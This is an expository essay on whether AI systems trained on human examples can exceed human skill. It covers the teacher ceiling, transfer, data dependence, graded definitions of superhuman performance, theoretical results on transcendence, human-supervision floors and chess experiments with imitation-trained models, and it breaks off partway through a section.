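# From human-level skill to superhuman general intelligence: learning from human examples, skill transfer and dependence on data

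## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems outperform everyone at some tasks, including chess and Go, and match skilled people at a growing number of others. AI researchers disagree about whether a system that has reached human level in one domain, or its successors, will go on to surpass people in every domain. Those who expect this reason that machine skill rises with computing power and better methods, and that nothing special happens at the human level, so a system that reaches that level will pass smoothly through it, first in its own domain and then in general.

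*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It uses *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) for a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. By these definitions AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is superhuman in one domain but is not an ASI. The inference has to get from superhuman skill in one domain to superhuman skill on virtually all tasks.

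In its current form, the argument usually starts from AI research. It holds that once AI systems can do this research, each generation will build a better successor, and general superintelligence will soon follow. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls this almost the default story of AI progress. He cites the scenario *AI 2027*, which predicts that the full automation of coding will lead, within a year, to systems far better than the best people at every cognitive task. Reed thinks this will not happen.

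### Three claims against the inference

Critics of the inference make three claims that are easy to run together.

The *teacher ceiling* is the claim that a learner trained on examples cannot perform better than the best of its teachers, the people or systems that made the examples. Genewein and colleagues discuss a related "abstraction barrier", where a system that learns mainly from the products of human thought may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it from before Newton, and think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents a softer version in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which treats the quality of expert work as a level above which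 good training data become harder to make, so that progress would slow there but not stop.

*Weak transfer* is the claim that skill gained in one domain does little to improve performance in another. Reed holds that AI systems become good at what they get the chance to practise. As evidence, he cites their uneven abilities, such as outscoring Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while consistently losing at tic-tac-toe.

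*Data dependence* is the claim that learning each new skill requires a large amount of data from that skill's domain. The usual measure is *sample efficiency*, which is high when a learner needs little data to reach a given level of skill. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, teaching a current model each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example solutions and marking schemes. Reed argues that, for most tasks, the available text describes the work but does not record anyone doing it, so training on it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

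Each claim can be true while the other two are false. A learner might be unable to exceed its teachers, yet need only a dozen examples of any skill and carry what it learns freely between domains. It would soon equal the best person in every field but surpass none. If weak transfer is the only true claim, a learner could become better than anyone alive at any trade within a day, but would have to start the next trade from nothing. This would be more of an inconvenience than a barrier, because its owners could repeat the day's training for every trade. Data dependence is a little harder to imagine on its own, because good transfer should reduce the need for data, but the reduction may be too small. Learning French might halve the number of examples a system needs for another language, and the system might then translate better than its teachers. For a language with few written records, though,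 even half of a very large number could be more examples than exist.

Forethought thinks weak transfer and data dependence are probably linked in practice, since both leave a system weak wherever data are scarce. It also distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess generalises badly to Go, but the same learning algorithm can master either game, given training on it. Weak transfer in a network is therefore poor evidence about the range of tasks its learning algorithm can master.

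### How these systems learn

Most of the dispute concerns language models, which learn from very large bodies of text. Given the words "The capital of Switzerland is", a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, say 0.6 to Bern, 0.3 to Zurich and 0.1 to Geneva. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually follows. If that word is Bern, the penalty is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. The procedure shifts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the penalty will be smaller next time; at a probability of 0.9 it would be 0.11. Repeating this step over a vast number of sentences produces a *base model*, a language model that has learned to predict text and has not yet gone through any reinforcement learning.

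The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If the text had said "Zurich", the same procedure would have pushed the model towards Zurich. This is *imitation learning*: training a system to reproduce the outputs or actions recorded in examples, without a measure of how good they are. Predicting what someone wrote is different from sharing the limits of what they knew, though people understandably suspect a teacher ceiling here. The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives an example in "How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?" The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night without ever finding the laws behind it. A model that had to predict his next entry would incur a smaller penalty if it captured those laws.

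*Temperature* is a setting that controls how software draws each word from a trained model's probabilities. At temperature 1 it uses the probabilities unchanged, so Zurich comes out three times in ten. At temperature T it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At 0.5, squaring and rescaling turn 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer, Bern.

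*Reinforcement learning* trains a model with rewards instead of examples. Suppose a model writes eight attempts at the problem 17 × 24. A short program compares each final number with 408 and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the training procedure then makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Nobody shows the model how to do the multiplication. A reward from an automatic check like this, or from a software test that the model's code passes, is a *verifiable reward*. Dwarkesh Podcast likens the process to making data, in which one uses computation and the checker to find good attempts, then trains the model to predict them. This can work only if the model already has some chance of producing a correct attempt, since otherwise there is nothing to reward.

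Rewards can also come from people's ratings. The economist Tom Cunningham, who wrote one of the few direct treatments of the subject, distinguishes training on ratings from imitation because a rating reflects how people judge answers, not how they write them (Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*). He still counts it as imitation when a model trains on answers that people were paid to write for that purpose, but the model is then imitating a narrower group of people.

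In *self-play*, a system improves by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. For example, two copies of a noughts-and-crosses program begin with random moves, the rules determine who wins, and training makes the winner's moves more likely, so the next opponent is slightly stronger. Cunningham does not count this as imitation either, because the program learns directly whether it has won, without relying on human opinion.

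*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A large model might write out solutions to ten thousand algebra problems, which a small model then learns to reproduce. This is imitation of a machine teacher, which may even be a slower version of the learner. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, used its network to guide a search through possible continuations. It then trained the network on what the search found, and the improved network guided a better search.

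Developers of current language models combine several of these methods. Genewein and colleagues report that the stages after general text prediction, which often include reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have begun to use as much computation as text prediction itself, or more. Even if someone proved that imitation has a ceiling, the proof would therefore cover only part of how such a model acquires its skills.

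### Four grades of superhuman performance

The word "superhuman" needs as much care as the training methods. Cunningham distinguishes four grades, each of which compares the computer's error with a different human standard. Write a for the correct answer to a question, â₁ to âₘ for the answers of m people, and E for the average over all questions. The computer's error is the average of the squared distance between its answers and the correct ones. The computer is superhuman in a given sense if that error is no larger than the following:

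- **Weak:** the average person's error, (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²].
- **Medium:** the error of people's averaged answer, E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ âᵢ)²].
- **Strong:** the error of the best single person, minᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²].
- **Super-strong:** the error of the best person on each question, E[minᵢ (a − âᵢ)²].

Suppose that a farmer, a baker and a sailor guess three weights in kilograms.

| | True weight | Farmer | Baker | Sailor | Averaged answer |
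|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calf | 40 | 41 | 46 | 45 | 44 |
| Sack of flour | 25 | 27 | 26 | 34 | 29 |
| Anchor | 30 | 32 | 39 | 31 | 34 |
| Mean squared error | | 3 | 39.3 | 35.7 | 16 |

The farmer's guesses are off by 1, 2 and 2 kilograms, which gives a mean squared error of (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. The mean of the three people's errors is 26, so a computer with an error of 26 or less is superhuman in the weak sense. The medium grade requires 16 or less, because the averaged answer is always 4 kilograms too high. The strong grade requires 3 or less, to match the farmer, who is the most accurate of the three. The super-strong grade requires 1 or less, because it uses the best guess for each item: the farmer's for the calf, the baker's for the flour and the sailor's for the anchor, each off by 1 kilogram. A computer with an error of 2 would therefore meet the strong grade but not the super-strong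 one.

Suppose instead that three of the guesses miss in the other direction, so that the baker puts the calf at 34 and the anchor at 21, and the sailor puts the flour at 16. Everyone is exactly as far from the truth as before, so the weak, strong and super-strong standards stay at 26, 3 and 1. But the errors now partly cancel. The averaged answers become 40, 23 and 28, and the medium standard falls from 16 to about 2.7, which makes it harder to meet than the strong one instead of easier. Cunningham notes that the medium and strong standards have no fixed order in general. The example shows that their order depends on whether people tend to err in the same direction. The averaged guess for the calf is exactly right although no individual's is, so with enough cancellation an average could pass the super-strong standard too. The weak standard, however, is never harder than the medium or the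 strong, and the super-strong is never easier than the strong.

Cunningham thinks imitation can easily reach the weak, medium and strong grades, and he regards the super-strong grade as the interesting case. He describes five ways an imitator could outperform people, including averaging away noise and drawing on tacit knowledge.

### What counts as human level

Published claims of superhuman performance often rest on the easier grades. On many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, "superhuman" means only that a model has exceeded average human accuracy, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how the makers of language benchmarks calculated human scores in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* For a test of word meaning, the makers averaged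 the scores of individual annotators, which corresponds to the weak grade. Elsewhere they took a majority vote, which is closer to the medium grade, and for one reading test they compared a single worker's answer with the answers of others. Some of the annotators earned $3.60 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay held human scores down. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue was compared with the best human players when it played Garry Kasparov.

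The choice matters because human level is a range, often a wide one. Chess players have Elo ratings, computed from their results against one another, and a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten points in eleven games. Human ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level to superhuman level. The same group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years for Go.

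That seems to conflict with the popular memory of Go, in which programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to defeating a world champion within six months. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasts this sudden leap with the slower progress recorded by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Both accounts are accurate, because the six months cover only the top of the range. Whether progress through "human level" counts as fast depends a good deal on the starting point.

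One remedy is to state a percentile. The scale of Morris and colleagues, as summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles and reserves "superhuman" for performance above that of all people. Even so, the best human performance can change. AI Impacts observes that the human chess record is probably higher because the best players could learn from chess programs. Genewein and colleagues address this problem by fixing a date. They require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

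On some tasks, no system can be superhuman in the strictest sense, because human judgement defines the correct answer. Suppose a post on a website counts as offensive when most of a panel of raters call it offensive. At least one rater votes with the majority on every post, so the best rater on each post makes no error and the super-strong standard is zero errors. A computer can at best equal that. It can still do better than every individual rater if each of them is sometimes in the minority. Cunningham makes the same point about reading comprehension, since a sentence means what people take it to mean.

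Recognising objects in photographs only looks like a task of this kind, because whether there was a dog in front of the camera is a fact that people can get wrong. If the benchmark takes human labels as the truth, though, a system loses a mark for detecting a dog that the labellers missed. Cunningham suggests testing with newly taken photographs, where the testers know what was there, or with blurred copies of clear ones. Summarising documents is different again, because people judge the quality of the summaries, and they can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. A computer could therefore write a summary that readers prefer to anything a person has written.

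## What theory says about learners and their teachers

### The case for a ceiling

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give a short proof in *Transcendence* that a learner cannot score higher than its best teacher if it imitates perfectly and answers at temperature 1. Their main aim is to show how a model trained only to imitate can get past this teacher ceiling and outscore every one of its teachers, which they call *transcendence*.

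Suppose there are k teachers, and that teacher i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). Each question in the training data goes to one teacher, picked at random with equal chances, and the learner sees the question and the answer but not who gave it. The training penalty is lowest when the learner's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. With unlimited data, and no limit on what it can represent, the learner therefore ends up with the average of its teachers:

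f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

Now attach a reward to every answer, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The expected reward R is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

A learner that perfectly imitates several teachers can expect to score the average of their scores, so its expected score cannot exceed the best teacher's (Zhang and colleagues, Proposition 1). It is usually a good deal lower. If three teachers score 50, 60 and 90 on a test, the learner can expect about 67.

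Long tasks seem to make matters worse. A system that copies an expert's actions has examples only of situations the expert got into. Its first mistake may take it into a situation the expert never faced, where it has nothing to copy and is more likely to make a second mistake. Cunningham notes that people have used this problem to explain weaknesses in models that write text one word at a time. A learner that goes wrong on 1% of steps has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 steps without a mistake.

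The harm done by a learner's mistakes depends on whether it can recover from them. If each mistake spoils only its own step, a learner with an error rate of 1 in 100 spoils one step of a 100-step task on average. If the first mistake spoils every step after it as well, the number can be much higher. In a task of T steps, a first mistake at step t spoils T − t + 1 steps, and with an error rate of ε, the probability that it happens at that step is at most ε. Summing over all the steps gives an average of at most εT(T + 1)/2 spoiled steps, or about 50 in the 100-step task. This bound grows with roughly the square of the task's length, so a task twice as long can have about four times as many spoiled steps.

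This worst case assumes that the learner never recovers from a mistake. But examples from fallible teachers, such as amateur chess games, often include bad situations and people's responses to them. Compounding can also turn a learner's small advantage at each step into a large one over the whole task. If a teacher errs on 1% of steps and a learner on only 0.1%, the learner has about a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, compared with 37% for the teacher. The question is whether imitation can produce that small advantage at each step.

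### How a vote can beat the voters

A model can outperform the teachers it learns from if its sampling temperature is low and the teachers make different mistakes. For example, three teachers might answer the same three questions about capital cities and each get a different one wrong.

| Capital of | First teacher | Second teacher | Third teacher | Model's most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
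| Australia | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Canada | Ottawa | Toronto | Ottawa | Ottawa |
| Turkey | Ankara | Ankara | Istanbul | Ankara |
| Score | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

A perfect imitator gives Canberra a probability of 2/3 and Sydney 1/3. At temperature 1 its expected score is 2/3, the same as each teacher's, as Proposition 1 requires. The probability of Canberra rises to 0.8 at temperature 0.5 and to almost 1 near zero. The model then gives the answer that most of its teachers gave, as in a majority vote, and scores 3/3. If all three teachers had instead believed the capital was Sydney and got the other two capitals right, the model would have learned to answer Sydney with certainty, and the majority vote would score 2/3, the same as each teacher.

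Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats its best teacher at every sufficiently low temperature exactly when the vote beats that teacher. They also prove that a single teacher is enough if the teacher's errors are random. For example, on a test with four options per question, a teacher who guesses blindly 90% of the time and otherwise answers correctly picks the right option 32.5% of the time and each wrong option 22.5% of the time. The right option is still the most common, so a perfect imitator near temperature zero would answer every question correctly.

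Few people make mistakes in such a convenient pattern. The table also favors voting because no two teachers in it make the same mistake. Suppose instead that each teacher is right two-thirds of the time, that their errors are independent and that each question has only one possible wrong answer. A majority vote of three teachers is then right about 74% of the time, and a vote of eleven about 88%. The vote is still more accurate than any single teacher, but it needs many voters to get close to perfect accuracy.

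Voting can also make answers worse. Suppose one teacher knows all three capitals, while the other two make the same mistake about one. Sampling at temperature 1 scores 7/9 on average, because it sometimes gives the expert's answer for that capital. The vote scores 2/3, because the other two always outvote the expert on it. Low temperature therefore helps with scattered errors but reinforces popular ones, and popular misconceptions are not rare in the text that language models learn from.

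Zhang and colleagues, who went on to test the effect in chess, write that it offers no evidence of "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". On any single question, some teacher has already given the winning answer, and the model is better only because it gives that answer more reliably.

### Teachers who write about what they know

Proposition 1 also assumes that every teacher is equally likely to have answered any given question. In real text, lawyers write much of the material on law, and doctors write much of the material on medicine. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the term *skill denoising* for removing scattered errors by voting, and *skill selection* for what becomes possible when teachers mostly stick to their own subjects.

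A perfect imitator learns the average Σᵢ g(i|x) fᵢ(y|x), where g(i|x) is the probability that an answer to question x in the training data comes from teacher i, and fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that teacher i answers y. This average gives each teacher more weight on the kinds of question they answer more often. For example, a lawyer and a doctor might each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's, so that each scores 70% on a test with equal numbers of both kinds. If each wrote 80% of the training answers in their own field and 20% in the other's, their imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. It beats both teachers even when sampled at temperature 1, without voting. It would score 70% if they had written equal shares in both fields, and 58%, worse than either teacher, if each had written 80% of the answers in the other's field.

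Abreu and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 states a condition that any such success must meet. For two teachers a and b, with r_x(f) for the expected reward of f on question x, a learner can beat both only if

E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where E is the average over the test questions. Roughly, the teacher who gives the better answers to a question must also tend to be the one who supplies more of the text about it. In the example, the lawyer's lead on law questions is 0.4 and the lawyer's extra share of the text is 0.6, which multiply to 0.24. The medical questions give the same product, so the average is 0.24 and the condition holds.

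The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose that teacher a is always right, teacher b is always wrong, and a writes 90% of the text on every subject. The formula gives 0.8, which is above zero, yet the imitator scores 90% and its better teacher 100%. The proof starts from two stricter requirements. The mixture's score differs from a's only where the mixture follows b, so the mixture beats a only if b does better than a on average when each question is weighted by b's share of the text. The same must hold with a and b exchanged. In the example, b fails the first requirement because it is always wrong. Adding the two requirements gives the theorem, which is weaker than the two together.

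Cunningham calls the same mechanism *specialization* and mentions some subjects where it may fail. If the people who write most about a conspiracy theory understand the matter least, a model that predicts typical text about it will do worse than an average person. His other example is astrology, where a model will answer questions as an astrologer would. Whether specialization helps depends on who chooses to write about a subject, regardless of computing power.

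### Answers that no teacher could give

In selection, at least one teacher knows the answer. In what Abreu and colleagues call *skill generalization*, no teacher does, but a learner can put the answer together from what several of them know. Cunningham calls this *interpolation* and gives a small algebraic example, which can be restated with prices. One customer has seen a bill of 8 for coffee, a roll and an egg, and another of 6 for coffee and an egg, so she knows that a roll costs 2. A second customer has seen the same bill of 8 and one of 7 for coffee and a roll, so he knows that an egg costs 1. Neither customer can work out the price of coffee from their own bills, but anyone who reads both sets can calculate it as 8 − 2 − 1 = 5.

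The examples therefore contained the information, but a learner could reproduce all four bills without doing the subtraction. Abreu and colleagues ask when training would favour a learner that combines facts over one that merely stores them. In their model, teachers answer two-step questions, such as where the author of a certain novel was born, but only when they know both steps. The test consists of questions for which one teacher knows the author and another knows the birthplace.

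A learner that memorises needs one table entry for each two-step example in the training data. A learner that combines facts needs one entry for each single fact, plus a fixed amount of storage for the machinery that uses the result of one lookup to make the next. With 1,000 single facts and machinery the size of 50 entries, combining takes less storage than memorising once there are more than 1,050 different examples. If training selects the simplest solution that fits the data, the learner will start to combine facts beyond that number. It can then also answer questions that require facts from two different teachers.

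This argument assumes that learners prefer simple solutions, which seems roughly true of neural networks but does not follow from the training objective. It also requires two-step training examples, which must all come from teachers who know both steps. If each teacher knows only a few connected facts, there may never be enough of these examples. In a sense the learner still depends on data, because it needs a certain number of worked combinations before combining facts for itself becomes the simpler solution. A model that writes down the intermediate fact has an easier task, since some teacher knew each separate step. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call *skill discovery*, which is acquiring a skill that cannot be assembled from the teachers' knowledge.

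### Different priors and unspoken knowledge

Two of Cunningham's five mechanisms have no counterpart in that scheme. The first concerns *priors*, a learner's expectations before it sees any data. If a person records every observation she has made, and a computer with the same priors learns from the record, Cunningham's model implies that the computer will answer every question just as she does. With better priors, the computer could do better than she does from the same record, without a vote or a second teacher. For example, someone who expects the weather to stay the same will miss a cycle that a learner looking for cycles would find.

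Cunningham points out that such knowledge might be hard to get out of a language model. A model that predicts human text should answer a question about where Venus will be on 16 June as a person would. If it is instead given a record to complete that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should predict the observation, and might use a pattern that no astronomer has noticed. As real cases, he cites research from the 1950s onwards in which simple linear regression on a handful of cues predicted better than people, and sometimes better than clinical experts. Those were statistical models fitted to outcomes, though, and when he wrote he knew of no clear case of a language model that outperformed people because of its priors.

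The other mechanism draws on *tacit knowledge*, which people use in their judgements but cannot put into words. Most people can tell an attractive poster from an ugly one without being able to design an attractive one. Suppose a poster is defined by 20 yes-or-no choices, giving 1,048,576 possible posters. A person can rate any of them but cannot look through them all, and cannot explain the ratings well enough for anyone to calculate the best poster. A computer that has learned to predict the ratings can search for the combination with the highest predicted score. Cunningham cites a model trained on human ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He reasonably cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters rewarded.

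Training on ratings makes the teacher ceiling less important in practice, because the same people can be better judges than teachers. It does not refute the ceiling, though, because it is not imitation. Cunningham calls a computer super-strong if it is better than the best person on each question, and he thinks only interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge could achieve this. That is a little too strict, since averaging guesses can occasionally achieve it too, but he is right that voting and specialisation alone give no general reason to expect it.

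### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what people write, which is the task language models are trained on, can take more ability than writing it. (GPTs are OpenAI's language models.) He supposes that the internet contains a list in which every line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Writing a line is easy, because the writer can pick 89 and 97, multiply them and put 8,633 in front. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to know that 89 comes next.

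The training penalty is lower for models with that ability. There are 25 primes below 100, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over them incurs a penalty of ln 25, or about 3.2. A model that can factor the product incurs almost none, if the list always puts the smaller prime first. If the primes had several hundred digits, a computer could still write a line in a moment, but no known method could predict it in a practical amount of time on ordinary computers.

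Yudkowsky finds the same asymmetry in more ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the scientists may not have been able to predict. A writer may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict word by word. Even mistakes can be harder to predict than to make. An actor who knows exactly which errors a colleague will make in conversation, and can reproduce them on stage, need not be prone to those errors.

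This seems to contradict Proposition 1, which limits a perfect imitator to the level of its best teacher, but the example and the proposition use "teacher" in different senses. In the proposition, a teacher is whatever relation between questions and answers the examples record. Read from products to primes, the list is a perfect teacher, even though the person who compiled it may be unable to factor anything. A learner that reproduced the list perfectly would do no better than the list, but it would outperform that person. The limit is therefore set by what people have written down, which includes measurements, election results and the solutions to puzzles that people constructed by starting from the answer. The proposition does not determine how far this limit lies above what any person could answer unaided.

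The replies to Yudkowsky mostly accept that predicting text has no cap at human level. They object to his calling it "naked mathematical truth" that the task is harder than being a human, and to his conclusion that it would be surprising if GPTs came to think as people do. One reply observes that human brains also spend their time predicting, from what the eyes and ears take in, and that this task has no upper limit either. On this view, physicists who analysed particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider were getting better at predicting what their instruments would show. If the unlimited versions of both tasks are about equally hard, any difference between people and GPTs must come from what they have to predict, how they are built and how much computation they have.

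A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that the comparison is flawed because it holds the two tasks to different standards. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is clearly harder than predicting one's sensations well enough to get through the day, but the difference comes from the standards rather than the tasks. According to a later reviewer, Yudkowsky retreated in the comments to a weaker claim, that being human is not enough to solve the GPT's task. This is true, and it is all he needs to counter the view that a learner cannot surpass its teachers.

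The more important objection here is that training may not achieve everything its objective rewards. One critic imagines a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a system that wins a third of its games is playing at random and has not learned any cryptography.

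The list of primes may be a similar case. A model has limited capacity, and training tends to use it where it reduces the penalty most. Suppose that one word in a billion were the first prime on such a list, and that the primes were small enough to factor. Learning to factor would lower the average penalty by about three billionths. Almost anything else the model could learn about English would lower it more. Yudkowsky says that GPTs obviously will not learn to factor large numbers, and offers the list only to illustrate the principle.

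Experiments are therefore needed to find out what a real model learns. One test would ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then to predict what a person reasoning step by step about the outcome would say. If the step-by-step method gives better answers, part of the model's ability depends on reasoning steps that it copied from people. If the direct method does, the model has learned something about the news that its teachers did not write down. The critic who suggested the comparison expected each method to be better in some ways. By the end of 2024, a reviewer of the essay thought that the original question had lost its practical importance, because developers no longer relied only on predicting human text.

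### Floors under human supervision

When people's labels and ratings guide the training, a limit may come back in another form. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, a preprint, argues that a learner that depends on human signals will keep making some errors however much data and computing power it gets. The main theorem measures a predictor f in two ways. R\*(f) is its expected error against the correct answers, and R_H(f) is its expected error against what people say about them. There are three assumptions, besides some technical conditions:

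1. Everything that the learner finds out about the correct answers comes through the human signal.
2. With enough examples, training brings R_H down to the lowest value that this type of model can reach.
3. The predictors with the lowest R_H are not the ones with the lowest R\*. Even the best of them has a true error that exceeds the lowest possible one by some amount γ_H, which is greater than zero.

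The theorem concludes that, as the number of examples n grows, the excess error of the learned predictor fₙ stays at or above γ_H in the limit:

lim inf (R\*(fₙ) − R\*_opt) ≥ γ_H > 0

Here R\*_opt is the lowest true error that this type of model can reach. The proof takes only a few lines because the third assumption already implies the floor. If the predictor that agrees best with people is not the most accurate one, a learner that agrees with people as well as possible will not be the most accurate. The argument is correct, but the interesting question is when the third assumption holds.

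It holds for the teachers who all believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney, but not for errors that cancel out. If raters mark each statement as true or false and slip at random 30% of the time, the predictor that agrees with them most often is always right, so γ_H is zero. Rodriguez Dominguez lists annotation noise as one source of the floor, along with distorted preferences and the limits of language, but by the theorem's definition such noise leaves no floor once there are enough examples.

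The floor also doesn't prevent a learner from outperforming its teachers, although the paper calls it "human-bounded intelligence". The theorem compares the learner with the best possible predictor, not with the people who supplied the labels. Suppose that every rater errs on 20% of questions, with 5 percentage points due to a misconception they all share and 15 to their own slips. A learner that eliminates the slips by combining the raters' votes will never err on fewer than 5% of questions, but that is only a quarter of each teacher's error rate.

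Rodriguez Dominguez derives similar floors in six mathematical frameworks. The causal version is convincing. If people give the same labels to original paintings and good forgeries, a learner cannot tell from the labels which are which, however many it gets. The version for reinforcement learning from human ratings is wrong as stated. Rodriguez Dominguez claims that a bias in the ratings always leads to a worse result unless it is the same for every policy (way of choosing answers). But if raters overrate only the best answer, the bias differs between answers and the learner still chooses the best one.

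*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) derives a lower bound on how often a system will misjudge what a person wants. Suppose that the person wants one of M equally likely things, and that the feedback carries at most C bits of information about which one. By Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, the chance that the system picks the wrong one is at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M. With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of feedback, that is 1 − 5/10, so the system fails at least half the time. Better feedback on the same wish lowers the bound by raising C, but extra labels about other people's wishes do not help, because they carry no information about this one. The bound therefore applies to learning what someone wants from limited feedback, and much less to subjects like chess or arithmetic, where a system can find out what is correct without asking anyone.

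Rodriguez Dominguez's experiments provide little evidence of a floor in practice. In one of them, small models trained on people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies predicted further choices with 35% to 46% accuracy, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Their accuracy was also considerably higher with 16,000 training examples than with 2,000, so it is hard to interpret the result as a limit that more data cannot change.

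The paper's account of how to remove a floor is better supported. The first assumption fails when the learner gets information about the correct answers from somewhere other than people, for instance by running a program or looking something up. If that source settles the answer, the floor disappears. In a test with pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, a score based on human preferences picked the right one 70% of the time. An automatic check picked it every time, but this was guaranteed because the check used the answer key. In current training, verifiable rewards supply this kind of information wherever a reliable check exists, which takes the model outside the theorem. The theorem still applies where human opinion is the only measure available, and no amount of training there will remove a misconception that all the raters share.

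## Experiments in which a model imitates its teachers

### Chess learned from amateurs

Chess suits experiments on the teacher ceiling because ratings put teachers and student on one scale. For teachers, Zhang and colleagues used players on Lichess, a free chess site whose archive for January to October 2023 holds about a billion games. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated at or below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model, called a ChessFormer, has 50 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A ChessFormer reads a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learns to predict the next character. It is not given the board, the players' ratings or the rules.

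Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong open-source chess program, with 100 games at each of three reduced skill levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500. The first model was thus about 500 points above its best teacher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 95% against that teacher. Both models exceeded their teachers only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The third model, whose teachers were rated up to 1500, did not exceed them.

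The proof behind that prediction assumes that every teacher answers every question. In chess, most positions after about the fifteenth move have never occurred before, so the training games contain no votes on them. A ChessFormer has to apply what players did in similar positions. Zhang and colleagues mapped the model's internal representations of games and found that they separate decided positions from open ones. This suggests that the model has a useful measure of similarity, but it doesn't prove that voting works in new positions as it does in the theory.

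To find out where the improvement came from, they examined 100 games the first model had played at the low temperature. For every move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The gain was small in most positions but exceeded 5 points in a few. Weak players may play sensibly for most of a game and then make a serious mistake, but they do so at different moments, so a vote among them helps most where a single move matters a lot.

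Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity among its teachers. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. They checked this by measuring the entropy of players' moves in common positions, scaled from 0 to 1. In a position with four legal moves, entropy is 0 if everyone plays the same move, 0.5 if players split evenly between two moves, and 1 if they split evenly among all four. Entropy was highest in the games of players rated up to 1000 and lowest in the games of players rated up to 1500.

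The order fits the hypothesis, but three data sets are weak evidence. The measure covers mainly openings and endgames, where positions recur, and it counts a choice between two good moves as no less diverse than a choice between a good move and a blunder. A simpler explanation may be that both successful models stopped near 1500 because a network of this size cannot play much better without seeing the board. Training the same network on stronger players would help test this, since reaching 1800 would show that its size was not the limit.

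The same researchers gave a reading test to language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, and scores improved at lower temperatures. This supports the use of low temperatures but does not demonstrate transcendence, because nobody knows how the people who wrote the models' training text would have scored. Even in chess, 1500 is an amateur's rating. Zhang and colleagues' caution about novel solutions applies here, because a player can blunder less often than her teachers without finding any move that they could not.

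### Invented facts and simulated teachers

Abreu and colleagues gained more control by inventing both the facts and the teachers. They took a network of facts from the online database Wikidata and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no model could know the facts in advance. Simulated teachers, each with some true and some false beliefs, then wrote paragraphs about these fictional people and places. The researchers trained a language model on the paragraphs and had it complete sentences such as "The birthplace of X is".

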